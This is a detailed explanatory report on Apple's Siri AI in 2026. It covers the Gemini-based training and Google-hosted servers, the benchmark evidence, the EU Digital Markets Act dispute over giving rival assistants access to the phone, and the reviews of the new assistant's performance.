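In January, Apple and Google said that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". Private Cloud Compute then consisted of Apple's chips in Apple's data centers, so readers could reasonably have concluded that Google would not host any of Apple Intelligence. In June, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers without changing its name, so the January statement was still true but now included hosting by Google.

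Cloud Pro needs this arrangement because Apple built it for NVIDIA chips, which NVIDIA says belong to its Blackwell generation. Those chips and the Intel processors beside them use "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine while a program works on it. This is meant to prevent even Google, which owns the computers, from seeing the data.

Apple did not consider that protection sufficient by itself. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its engineers describe several additions:

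- Apple devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Google owns the machines but can't substitute its own program.
- A permanent public-style ledger, to which Apple can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them, records every piece of Google hardware in the system. This makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine.
- For parts that could leak user data, evidence about the software has to come from security hardware made by at least two independent companies. An attacker who compromised one company's chip would still have to defeat the other's.

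Apple said the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a preview period that summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's. The companies had not said how much capacity Apple was using or in which regions.

Apple invites outside experts to inspect its servers, which is unusual for a cloud service. It gave auditors and selected researchers early access in 2024, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. It also publishes the programs its servers run, and researchers can run the same software on a Mac and check that the live servers use it. For the Google servers, Apple has promised to publish the programs and to provide research tools and access to working machines in a special research mode. Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the host machines, according to Google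 Cloud's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

Inspection has limits, though, because Apple publishes only part of the source code, the version of a program that people can read. Apple also doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let a researcher compile the source code and confirm that the result matches the program on the server. An expert can establish which program is running, but would have to take apart the compiled version to learn everything it does. Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on the device and finished their tests in March 2026, before Apple extended the system to Google.

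### What does "built with Gemini" mean?

In January the companies said the new models would be "based on" Gemini. On June 8 Apple called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models" in its press release, while its security engineers wrote of using "the technologies behind" Gemini. The later phrases give Apple more of the credit, and none of the three specifies what Google contributed.

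Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, was more specific in the talk to journalists. He said Apple had trained AFM 3 Cloud, the image model and the two on-device models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting scores for its answers. He said Apple had then "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Engineers give a large "teacher" model many tasks, such as summarizing an email in one sentence, and collect its answers. They then adjust a smaller "student" model until its answers resemble the teacher's. The student gains some of the teacher's skill without containing any of its parameters, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes unless engineers filter them out.

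This differs from fine-tuning, which The Information had reported in January. A company fine-tunes a model by further training a copy of its parameters, so the finished model is a modified version of the original.

Federighi said Apple used "none" of Google's assistant, the models Google offers its customers, or the Gemini app's code. Siri doesn't rely on Google Search for world knowledge either. This means Siri doesn't simply pass questions to the same Gemini that anyone can use.

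His answer doesn't rule out that Apple's models began as copies of a Gemini model that Google does not offer to the public. Apple says all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, but doesn't say whether that foundation came from Google. Apple trained them on cloud TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out.

MacRumors summed up Google's contribution as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, another DeepLearning.AI article, later misattributed that phrase to Subramanya. The mistake matters because it credits him with a broader denial than he made. In his quoted remarks, he described one stage of the training and did not say where the models started.

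Simon found one trace of Google in Core Advanced. The model divides text into tokens using the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3. It would have this vocabulary if Apple had started from a Google model. But sharing a vocabulary also makes distillation easier, because the student and teacher split every sentence in the same places and engineers can compare their predictions token by token. Apple could also have taken the vocabulary without any deal, since Gemma is free and publicly available, so the shared vocabulary can't settle the question.

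Less is known about Cloud Pro, the model for the hardest requests, than about the other models. Subramanya left it out when he described the refining, and said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". In June MacStories guessed that Cloud Pro was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, and that AFM 3 Cloud was based on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. MacStories described this as an inference.

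For four of the five models, the public evidence supports taking "built with Gemini" to mean only that Google's models helped train Apple's. For Cloud Pro, Google also supplies the data centers, and the model may be closer to Gemini itself. It is therefore misleading to say that the whole system runs on Gemini or that Apple built its models alone.

Apple said in June that it does not train its foundation models on private personal data or people's interactions with its products. But in October, MacRumors found that a test version of the Apple TV software had an "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" setting, where Apple asks people to "help improve foundation models and Siri". Apple may regard data that people agree to share as an exception, but its June statement did not mention one.

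### How good are the models?

Apple's main evidence is a set of comparisons by its own human graders. In most of these, the graders chose the better of two answers, one from an old model and one from a new one. They scored the voices out of five.

| Test | New model | Older Apple system |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers, AFM 3 Cloud | Preferred on 64.7% of prompts | 8.7% |
| Text answers, AFM 3 Core | Preferred on 45.6% of prompts | 23.3% |
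| Questions about images, AFM 3 Cloud | Preferred on 37.8% of prompts | 9.6% |
| Dictation, Core Advanced | Preferred in 44.7% of comparisons | 17.6% |
| Siri's voice, general speech, Core Advanced | 4.15 out of 5 | 3.87 |
| Siri's voice, conversational speech, Core Advanced | 4.24 out of 5 | 3.82 |

The percentages don't add up to 100, presumably because graders often had no preference. Excluding those cases, AFM 3 Cloud won about 88% of its text comparisons and AFM 3 Core about 66%, so the server model improved much more than the small on-device model. Apple says listeners can readily notice a difference of 0.1 in the voice scores.

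Cloud Pro's lead over AFM 3 Cloud was smaller. Graders were about 10% more satisfied with its text answers, and it did 14% better in math. Apple published no figures for tasks that require tools, although it gives such tasks as a main reason for having Cloud Pro. Siri also struggled with these tasks in the summer tests when one action depended on the result of another.

All these tests compare Apple's newer models only with its older ones, which were not strong. In 2025 Apple's server model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at understanding images, according to Apple's own results, reported by The Decoder. Dittmar and colleagues tested the server model that was running between December 2025 and March 2026 on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.7% to 22.8% ahead of it, and the gap was wider on a harder version of the test.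 On some engineering and science questions, Apple's model repeated the same reasoning and never gave an answer.

A model can beat that predecessor easily and still be well behind its rivals. Apple promised benchmark results in a technical report "later this summer" but doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

There is little independent evidence about AFM 3. Simon's math test covers one on-device model. In September, Viticci called Apple's new models "vastly behind" the leading ones on benchmarks, but he linked only to a Reddit post about a single score. He also found them subpar in his own use, and could not see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. These results all suggest that Apple's models trail the leading ones, which is more believable because its older model was far behind. But there are too few results to show how far behind AFM 3 Cloud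 and Cloud Pro are.

Better comparisons should now be easier. Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off a Mac's security protections to put their own questions to Apple's server model, because Apple offered no general way to do so. Viticci lists Cloud Pro among iOS 27's additions to the Shortcuts action "Use Model". Anyone with a supported device could use that action to send Cloud Pro test questions, though Apple's usage limits may slow a benchmark with thousands of them.

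## How open is Siri to rival assistants, and why was it withheld from iPhones in the EU?

Siri can be "open" to a chatbot such as Claude in two ways. Siri can pass Claude a question and show the answer, or Claude can get the same access to the iPhone as Siri, so that it can search the user's messages and act in apps itself. Apple already lets ChatGPT answer questions inside Siri, and the Extensions system that Gurman described in March would offer the same to other chatbots. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the second kind of openness, equal access to the device, and the dispute over that requirement has kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU.

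### Other chatbots inside Siri

Siri has been able to use ChatGPT since iOS 18.2, released in December 2024. Under the terms Apple set out in June 2024, Siri asks the user before it sends ChatGPT a question, along with any documents or photos, and then shows the reply. Apple hides the user's internet address, and OpenAI is not supposed to store the request. If users connect their own ChatGPT account, OpenAI's data policies apply instead.

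If the user consents, OpenAI receives the question and its attachments, but this doesn't let ChatGPT search the phone. Siri could answer Rockwell's question about the potluck because it can look through text messages, but someone who asked ChatGPT the same question would have to supply the messages.

The Siri app in iOS 27 lets people choose ChatGPT themselves by pressing and holding the text field, tapping "Ask…" and picking from a list (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). In the June beta Mendes described, the only choices were Siri and ChatGPT.

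Apple itself chose ChatGPT, but Extensions would let users add any chatbot app that supported it. MacRumors expected Extensions on the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Bloomberg described the plan as part of Apple's attempt to catch up with other companies in AI. If people could reach their preferred chatbot through Siri, a weak answer from Apple's own models would matter less.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Claude, Gemini or another chatbot this way as of December 2026. Mendes was describing an early beta and thought Apple could add others later, so the list may have changed.

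The privacy terms for Extensions are also unclear. Apple negotiated its arrangement with OpenAI directly, and Extensions was meant to make such negotiations unnecessary. Apple would have to impose the same rules on every developer or leave users subject to each company's own policy. Hiding users' IP addresses might not hide who they are, because people are usually signed in to their Claude or Gemini app.

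Even if users could choose from many chatbots, Siri would still carry out the actions on the phone. Claude could suggest a reply to an email, for example, but Siri would find the email and send the reply.

### What does the Digital Markets Act require?

The DMA sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which companies and products the rules cover. Apple's covered products are the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. The Mac and Vision Pro operating systems are not covered, so Apple could release Siri AI on those devices in the EU without opening them to rivals.

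Article 6(7), the law's interoperability rule, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' products free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. If Siri can search messages and send a text on an iPhone, another assistant should be able to as well. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that this access is "subject to user consent".

A security exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect its operating system, provided that it can justify them. Apple may therefore place some safeguards on a rival assistant's access to the phone, and much of the argument is about how many it may impose.

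The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, or up to 20% for repeated violations. For Apple, 10% is tens of billions of dollars. The Commission can also add daily penalties.

Before fining a gatekeeper, the Commission can open specification proceedings. It has six months to consult the company and its competitors, and then lists the measures the company must take. It used this process to tell Apple how to make iPhones work better with other companies' watches and headphones. In January 2026 it opened similar proceedings about the Android features that Google's Gemini uses.

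### Apple's case against opening the iPhone

Apple announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026. In a statement the same day, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company said EU regulators wanted it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". Apple said an outside assistant could then read and send messages, buy things, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what it did. The company said it would have to provide this access as soon as it released Siri AI in the EU.

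Siri AI relies on an index of everything on the phone, and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, warned in the French technology site Numerama that an outside company could read people's messages or delete their photos without their knowledge. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* translated his remarks. Apple also pointed out that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal data, which is a real risk for Siri as well.

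Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between the data on the phone and another company's AI model. The Financial Times reported on July 1 that this layer would let rival assistants use personal information without full access to it (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

Apple has not published a design, but the developer Kyle Howells came up with a useful test. He imagined a user asking for directions to "the place my friend said we should go swimming". With an intermediary, the request would probably go like this:

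1. The user asks Claude, which has no direct access to the messages on the phone.
2. Claude asks the Trusted System Agent to find the place the friend suggested.
3. Apple's software searches the messages and returns the name of a lake.
4. Claude asks for directions to the lake, and Apple's software checks that the user has allowed it to use Maps.

This would limit the damage from a hijacked assistant, which could get one answer at a time instead of a copy of every message. But Howells objected that Apple's software would be doing the part that requires intelligence. If it missed the friend's message, a better model from another company could not correct the mistake. Testers had this trouble with Siri over the summer, when it often failed to find older messages and emails.

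Apple offered to phase in the new software over 18 months and wanted to release Siri AI on iPhones in the EU in the meantime. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal it made.

### Which devices were affected?

EU users did not get Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad, including the Siri app, the new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera. Developers in the EU also could not test the new features for their iPhone and iPad apps, which put them at a disadvantage even with customers outside the EU.

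Apple's June 8 announcements conflicted on whether Siri AI would be available on the Apple Watch in the EU, which led to conflicting press reports. iClarified's *Apple Says DMA Will Delay Siri AI on iPhone and iPad* (2026) and The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reported that it would. Apple said in its EU statement that it would not, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) also listed the watch among the excluded devices.

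Three weeks after iOS 27 came out, Siri AI was still unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU, where only Mac and Vision Pro owners could use it, according to *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026), an article in the French edition of Tom's Guide.

### The Commission's reply

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered Apple at a press conference that week. He confirmed "a few contacts" with the company but said it had been "unable to develop interoperability solutions that meet essential E.U. privacy and security standards". He said Apple had then asked for an exemption from its obligations for at least 18 months, which he said was "not an option".

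Regnier repeated the argument in a LinkedIn statement, which Gruber reproduced in full. He wrote that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from introducing features in the EU, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He argued that if the Commission had granted the exemption, EU consumers could not have chosen any AI agent other than Siri AI.

By mid-August the European Commission had published a longer answer in its public Q&A on the DMA. It said Apple "did not develop a concrete proposal for interoperability that would comply" with the law, and wrote, "It is not for Apple to decide who gets to innovate." It also warned that an exemption could entrench Apple's position in AI while the market was still young.

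Apple and the Commission both say they are protecting users, but they disagree about who should decide which companies to trust. In a post collected in Tsai's *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), the developer Amy Worrall interprets the EU's position to be that a gatekeeper can't treat itself as inherently more trustworthy than other companies. If Apple's AI may use a person's data, that person should be able to let another company's AI use it too.

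### Which claims hold up?

Apple and the Commission agree that Apple wanted to release Siri AI before rivals had equivalent access. Apple calls the 18-month period a gradual rollout, while the Commission calls it an exemption. Gruber, who mostly sides with Apple, saw nothing in Regnier's LinkedIn statement that contradicted the company.

Regnier was also right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI. But it sets a condition that Apple had not met, and releasing the product anyway would have risked a large fine. Google took that risk when it offered Gemini on Android phones in the EU, and later had to deal with regulators. Apple chose to withhold Siri AI, citing the DMA.

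Apple and the Commission disagree about how much work Apple had put into the Trusted System Agent. Apple told reporters that it had given regulators its plans for Siri AI and a technical proposal six months earlier. According to Gruber, Apple sent a team that included engineers to Brussels and asked whether the system would comply if Apple built it. In his summary, the Commission replied that it would answer only after Apple had built it. A Commission official told the Financial Times that contact on the subject was limited and that Apple had offered little beyond the general concept.

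Gruber found Apple more credible because its executives spoke on the record and the official was anonymous. That argument is weaker now that the Commission has said much the same thing under its own name. Neither side has published the proposal, so outsiders can't judge how detailed it was.

The Financial Times reported that Apple had not built the Trusted System Agent and wanted assurances before starting. This supports Regnier's claim that Apple had no working solution to offer. It doesn't show that Apple was "unable" to develop one, or that the software, which nobody could have tested before it was built, would have fallen short of EU standards.

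Apple's claim about "nearly unlimited access" rests on its own account of private talks. The consent requirement, the security exception and the Commission's July decision on Android are all evidence against it. The Android decision is the closest thing to a public statement of what the Commission might ask of Apple. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), it covers twelve features that rival assistants should be able to use. For five of them, Google may first require an assistant to pass a certification process that Google runs.

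But Apple made its claim before that decision. The Commission's April draft had left Google much less discretion, and Apple had formally objected to it, partly on the grounds that it would give rivals access for purposes that Google did not pursue with its own services. Apple's fears were therefore more reasonable in June than by late July. Even after the final decision, Gruber could not see Apple accepting similar terms, especially letting outside assistants run in the background without restriction.

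Apple's argument is hard to reconcile with its release of Siri AI on Macs in the EU, because other companies' software already has fairly free access to files on a Mac, as Pixel Envy noted. Tsai made a similar point about the iPhone, where people can already install email and calendar apps that contain AI. An email app has to connect to the user's mail server, which he considered riskier than letting an assistant search messages already on the phone. Apple could reply that people expect tighter restrictions on an iPhone than on a computer. That would be a reason for safeguards, but it wouldn't explain why only Apple's assistant should have the access.

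### Was Apple really trying to comply?

Apple said on June 8 that it would "continue working" to bring Siri AI to the EU. But Numerama reported from its interview with Joswiak that no Apple engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. AppleInsider's William Gallagher wrote that Apple no longer knew what to work on. Apple's statement and Numerama's report could both be true if Apple meant that it would keep negotiating, but few readers would have understood it that way.

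The Commission had other reasons to be wary of a promise from Apple. In March the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, reported that Apple had received 56 formal interoperability requests under the DMA and had not built a new solution for any of them, according to The Next Web. Of the 16 closed requests that were public, Apple had rejected ten on technical grounds. In a submission dated September 24, 2025, nine months before the Siri dispute became public, Apple (2025) had also recommended that the EU repeal the DMA and replace it with something more suitable.

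Tsai compared Apple's complaint to the experience of developers who sell through the App Store. Apple doesn't approve an app that breaks its rules because the developer promises to fix it later, and it won't say in advance whether an idea would pass. He had some sympathy for Apple, since building something that regulators might reject is risky. Gruber estimated that Apple could lose up to two years of work on a complex system for one market.

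Specification proceedings could reduce that risk because they end with a list of what the company must do. The Android case took about six months. But the list is binding, and Apple might like its own no better than the one Google got.

### From June to December 2026

The public argument peaked in June. Gruber thought Apple had never been so strident about the DMA, and he saw no middle ground. European officials told the Financial Times that they had received hundreds of emails from people who blamed the EU for the missing assistant. One official said a spokesperson had received death threats.

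On June 30 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission called the exchange "constructive". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks as Siri AI* that neither side said what they had agreed, and suspected it was very little.

Commentators disagreed about how much pressure Apple was under. The economist Fiona Scott Morton thought Apple would not want to wait long before selling phones with the new Siri to hundreds of millions of Europeans. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) also argued that Apple's compliance would determine whether the EU needed to investigate its partnership with Google. Tsai doubted that the delay would hurt Apple much. Unhappy iPhone owners could switch to Android, but Google was in trouble over the same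 law, and neither company had to worry about a third competitor.

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14 without Siri AI for iPhones in the EU. Aymeric reported that Bloomberg's Power On newsletter said on October 4 that the feature would not launch there before 2027 and that the wait could be much longer. According to the newsletter, Apple had expected frustrated customers to turn against the regulators, but so far they had not.

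The tone had improved by the end of October, when Apple described its work with the EU as "constructive". According to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the journalist Malte Kirchner said on his podcast that someone at an Apple event had told him the prospects were better than the company's footnotes suggested. This is weak evidence because it is secondhand and the source is unnamed.

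Apple and the Commission had also reached a compromise in a separate DMA dispute about selling apps outside the App Store. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* quotes Apple crediting "close collaboration with the European Commission". mobiFlip thought the compromise had cleared the way for Siri AI. It may have improved relations, but it did not settle what access rival assistants should get.

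Two writers expected Siri AI to reach EU iPhones in spring 2027. mobiFlip guessed that it would come with iOS 27.5, when Apple might also remove the beta label. The site suspected that Apple had blamed the EU to cover for an unfinished product. That can't be the whole explanation, because Apple had released the same unfinished product on Macs in the EU, where it worked in French.

Aymeric based his estimate on the first Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones about five months after their US release. The same gap after September 14 would actually end in mid-February. More importantly, one earlier delay is weak evidence of how long this one will last, because resolving the disagreement depends on software Apple had not started building in the summer. As of early December, Apple does not appear to have announced a date or said whether it had started work on the Trusted System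 Agent.

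## When was the new Siri released, and how well does it work?

Developers could try Siri AI on June 8, 2026, the day Apple announced it, and the public got it with iOS 27 on September 14. Apple still called Siri AI a beta then. Most of the detailed tests date from the summer, when Apple was still changing the software.

### From the first beta to iOS 27.2

The first developer betas for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro included Siri AI, and the Apple Watch was to get it in a later beta, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, describes having to join a waitlist as well as install the software, though he was using Siri AI within about a week of the announcement.

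Public betas followed in July. Apple had promised Siri AI only for "later this year", so nobody outside the company yet knew whether it would arrive with iOS 27 or months later. Apple clarified the timing at its iPhone event on September 9 and released Siri AI in English on September 14.

In March, Gurman reported that Apple was internally labeling some of the features "Preview". Shortly before WWDC, he added that the new Siri as a whole still carried "beta" and "preview" labels inside the company, and that Apple might introduce a waitlist in September, according to MacRumors. The new Siri was still labeled a beta at release, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026). Apple also introduced a waitlist, three months earlier than Gurman had suggested. It is less clear whether customers also had to wait in September.

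A beta label means people should expect faults, but it doesn't indicate how long the faults will last. Apple kept the label on the original Siri for two years after its 2011 launch. One MacRumors reader recalled that Gmail had spent five years in beta, but added that it had worked.

At the September event, Apple promised Siri AI in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. On October 26, Apple announced the new languages and released iOS 27.2, which let Siri recall earlier conversations, such as one in which it had recommended a restaurant. Anyone who reviewed Siri AI before then did not have this feature.

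### Which devices can run it?

Siri AI needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence. The supported iPhones are the 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max, and the iPhone 16 and later models. Apple Intelligence has also supported iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later since 2024. In October 2026, Apple announced an Apple TV 4K that works with Siri AI.

Some features need newer hardware. Users can adjust how expressive Siri's voice is only on the most powerful devices. In June, Popular Science listed these as the iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and iPhone Air, as well as iPads (M4 or later) and Macs (M3 or later) with at least 12 GB of memory. iPhone 16 owners can therefore use Siri AI but not all of its voice settings, even though Apple sold that phone on the promise of a better Siri.

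### China

Siri AI was not available on iPhones in China as of early December 2026, and Apple does not appear to have given a release date. The regulatory obstacles there are separate from the dispute that kept it off iPhones in the EU.

China is getting some of the older Apple Intelligence features first. *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (Mendes, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report of the plan on October 14. Apple then confirmed it on its Chinese website, according to Hüber in *Qwen-Chatbot*. Testing began in early November with the first beta of iOS 27.3, and Apple planned the full release for December. The features include notification summaries and tools for rewriting and proofreading text. Apple is also using Qwen, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

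### Who has tested Siri AI?

Nobody appears to have published a large, controlled test of Siri AI. The evidence comes mainly from journalists and bloggers who used it on their own devices.

Of the summer reviews, Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026) and Mayo's *The New Siri AI* (2026) were the most enthusiastic. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* and Viticci's July column for MacStories were mixed.

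There are fewer detailed accounts of the released version. The technology writer David Pogue ran 125 tests in release week and later published a log of one day's requests, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026). Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, gave a short verdict in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (2026). *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), a podcaster's notes, is the most recent of the three.

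| Tester | When | Software | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide | June, for a week | Developer beta, on an iPhone 17 Pro | A solid foundation, but far less capable than Gemini |
| Gizmodo | June and July, for a month | First three developer betas, on an iPhone Air | A "quiet game-changer", with errors |
| MacStories | June and July, for a month | Developer betas | Much better than the old Siri, but inconsistent |
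| Engadget | July | Beta | "Practical but plain" |
| Mayo | Summer | Beta | Good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use |
| Pogue | September | Released version, after a summer with the beta | Far better than people expect |
| Heer | September | Released version | Very capable, but slow at some simple tasks |
| podfeet | October | Released version | Sometimes delightful, sometimes a failure |

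The harshest account of the beta came from RedShark News, which described forum posts about slow results, disappearing queries, misunderstood requests and lost conversations. RedShark did not test Siri or count the complaints, and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong. But the complaints are believable because reviewers saw similar faults. Gizmodo noted several crashes. Viticci sometimes asked a question aloud and got an error, then typed the same question a few seconds later and got an answer.

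### Everyday commands

Siri AI handles loosely worded requests better than its predecessor. In June Heer repeated the queries from a 2010 demonstration of the original Siri app, as he had done in 2018. Apple's older Siri had always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant. The first beta of Siri AI handled it flawlessly, he wrote in Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026). Mayo found that Siri usually interpreted his requests correctly even when dictation had misheard some of his words.

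Timers and alarms also worked well. Engadget's reviewer liked being able to set them without opening the Clock app. Reminders were less dependable for Viticci at MacStories. Siri listed the same tasks twice when he asked what was due that day. When he asked for his overdue tasks, it left some out, apologized when he objected, and then left some out again.

Siri handled questions about the phone's own settings poorly. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked how much storage was left, Siri named the menus to tap through instead of showing the figure. Siri failed to complete such requests for Engadget's reviewer and didn't explain why.

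After the release, users complained about simple commands. Heer found that Siri took several seconds to pause audio, which he thought should be instant. He remembered the old Siri as a little faster but wasn't certain. podfeet, who relies on Siri during long walks, wrote that it had become "very hit or miss" with iOS 27.

These complaints matter because the old Siri was already useful for this kind of command. One possible cause is that a language model now interprets requests that the old software matched to a short list. That takes more computing and gives Siri more ways to misread "pause".

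### Finding personal information

The summer tests disagreed most about personal context. In Gizmodo's test, Siri used notes and old messages to tell the reviewer what foods the reviewer's girlfriend liked, without having been told who she was. It also found the details of a flight to London. But when asked for group photos, it sometimes mistook the girlfriend for a sister, and when asked for photos with both sisters, it showed a blank space.

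Sparky Media's newsletter reported in June that Siri had found an email about a shirt order without being told the shop's name. According to RedShark News, Gurman got Siri to find a TV recommendation that a family member had sent weeks earlier.

Viticci, by contrast, said personal context had never worked for him. The testers had different amounts of data and kept it in different places. Engadget's reviewer normally used the Gmail app, but Siri found delivery updates only in Apple's Mail.

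One result from the released version suggests improvement. In October podfeet asked, "did I ever donate money to support Blip", a file-sharing app. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a reminder to donate, completed four days after the email. In the summer beta, Siri had failed to find an older email for Viticci. The podfeet result shows that the released version can search back to July 2025, but a single success can't show that Apple fixed the problem.

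Pogue's 125 tests included a harder question, "What are people waiting on me for?" To answer it, Siri has to recognize unanswered requests in many different messages, which a keyword search couldn't do. The answer is also hard to check, since the user may have forgotten a request that Siri missed.

### Answers from the web

Mayo considered general knowledge Siri's strongest area. He began going to Siri first for trivia questions because calling it up was quicker than opening ChatGPT. In Sparky Media's test, Siri correctly reported that the Los Angeles Dodgers had lost, when they would play next and who would pitch.

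The most convincing result came from Tom's Guide, because the reviewer already knew the answer. He asked Siri to find the efficiency figures in his own review of an Audi electric car and compare them with those of a Lucid he had also tested, and Siri got everything right.

Other answers were less reliable. Gizmodo's reviewer found that some of Siri's "facts" came from websites that did not seem reputable. When Viticci typed a request for Phoebe Bridgers' latest single, Siri offered a two-year-old EP, but it answered correctly when he asked aloud.

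People can also ask Siri about what the camera sees. In Italy, Siri correctly told Viticci that a ship in the harbor was the *Palinuro*, an Italian navy training vessel. He estimated that this took five seconds, compared with 20 to 30 for uploading a photo to ChatGPT. In Engadget's test, Siri identified a Muji pen and its nib size but could not recognize an unusual Ikea cup.

In September, Pogue used the released version at dinner when his friends were trying to name the three old women of Greek myth who shared one eye. One friend suggested the Muses, and Pogue thought it was the Furies. Siri correctly identified them as the Graeae.

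### Follow-up questions

Tom's Guide wrote that the June beta stumbled "a lot" over follow-up questions and lacked the flow of a conversation with Gemini Live, Google's voice mode. Viticci had no such trouble in July when he asked more about the ship, and he later continued the conversation in the Siri app. The reviewers tested different versions with different questions, so their reviews can't show whether Apple improved the feature in between.

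In September, PhoneArena described another problem, an "irritating bug" that cut Siri off in the middle of a prompt. Gurman had reported in February that test versions cut off people who spoke quickly.

Little published evidence shows how well the released version handles follow-up questions. The memory Apple added in iOS 27.2 also now lets users ask follow-up questions that refer to something Siri said in a different conversation.

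### Actions in apps

Mayo could look at a place in Maps and tell Siri to add it to his calendar for the weekend. Siri created the event and filled in the details, which he had found too tedious to do himself. Tom's Guide also used Siri to make calendar events from emails, including ones open in Gmail.

Siri failed at some tasks because the action they required did not exist. Tom's Guide's reviewer had used Gemini on a Samsung phone to order coffee and a donut through the delivery app DoorDash, which took more than two minutes, but Siri could not do this. Mayo explained that Siri can look at the screen but can't press buttons for the user, so it depends on the actions that developers have supplied. He contrasted this with Claude and Codex on the Mac, which can move the mouse and run commands until they finish a job.

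Siri also failed at actions that Apple said it supported. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked it to rotate a photo, it opened the cropping tool but left the reviewer to rotate the photo. If more developers offered actions to Siri, that would fix the DoorDash problem but not this one.

Siri often completed only part of a request with several steps, as in other summer tests. Gizmodo's reviewer asked it to find a Father's Day present and draft an email to the reviewer's mother suggesting it. Siri found an earlier idea, AirPods 4, and wrote the email but missed the instruction about who should receive it. For Sparky Media, Siri turned the shirt receipt into a note and later created a reminder, but left out the link it was supposed to add to the reminder.

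Pogue had a much better experience with the released version. He wrote that he had "largely *stopped opening apps*", because he could hold down the side button and ask Siri instead. His log also includes a failed request about Farmer's Fridge, a company that sells prepared meals.

### Is it as good as Gemini or ChatGPT?

Testers who compared the assistants' capabilities mostly ranked Siri behind its rivals. According to RedShark News, Gurman judged the June beta to be about as capable as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had been six months earlier. In September, PhoneArena still found Siri AI worse than Gemini in its own tests. Gemini could also turn a car's price sticker into an infographic for Tom's Guide's reviewer, but Siri could not.

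Siri did better when testers cared about convenience. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* tested it in release week on five tasks normally given to ChatGPT's voice mode and reported that it was surprisingly good. Viticci believed OpenAI's model was better, but he thought casual users of free ChatGPT might find Siri's answers similar and its access to their apps more useful.

These judgments are compatible because people use assistants for different tasks. A person who asks for a recipe may not notice the difference between two models but will notice having to open another app. Saving a few seconds at the start doesn't help someone who wants an infographic or a long research report if the assistant can't do the work.

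### What the reviews cannot measure

None of these reviews can provide a reliable error rate. For someone who makes ten requests a day, Siri would make about 15 errors a month if it were right 95% of the time, and about 30 if it were right 90% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't keep count could easily describe both versions as good but imperfect.

Testing a few requests reveals little about how reliably Siri answers. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026), published by Stuff in July, compared the two assistants directly. To illustrate the effect of sample size with invented scores, if an assistant answered nine of ten questions correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 113 correct answers out of 125, the number of requests Pogue tried, the range would be about 84% to 95%. Both ranges also assume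 that the questions are a random sample of what people ask, but reviewers choose questions that interest them.

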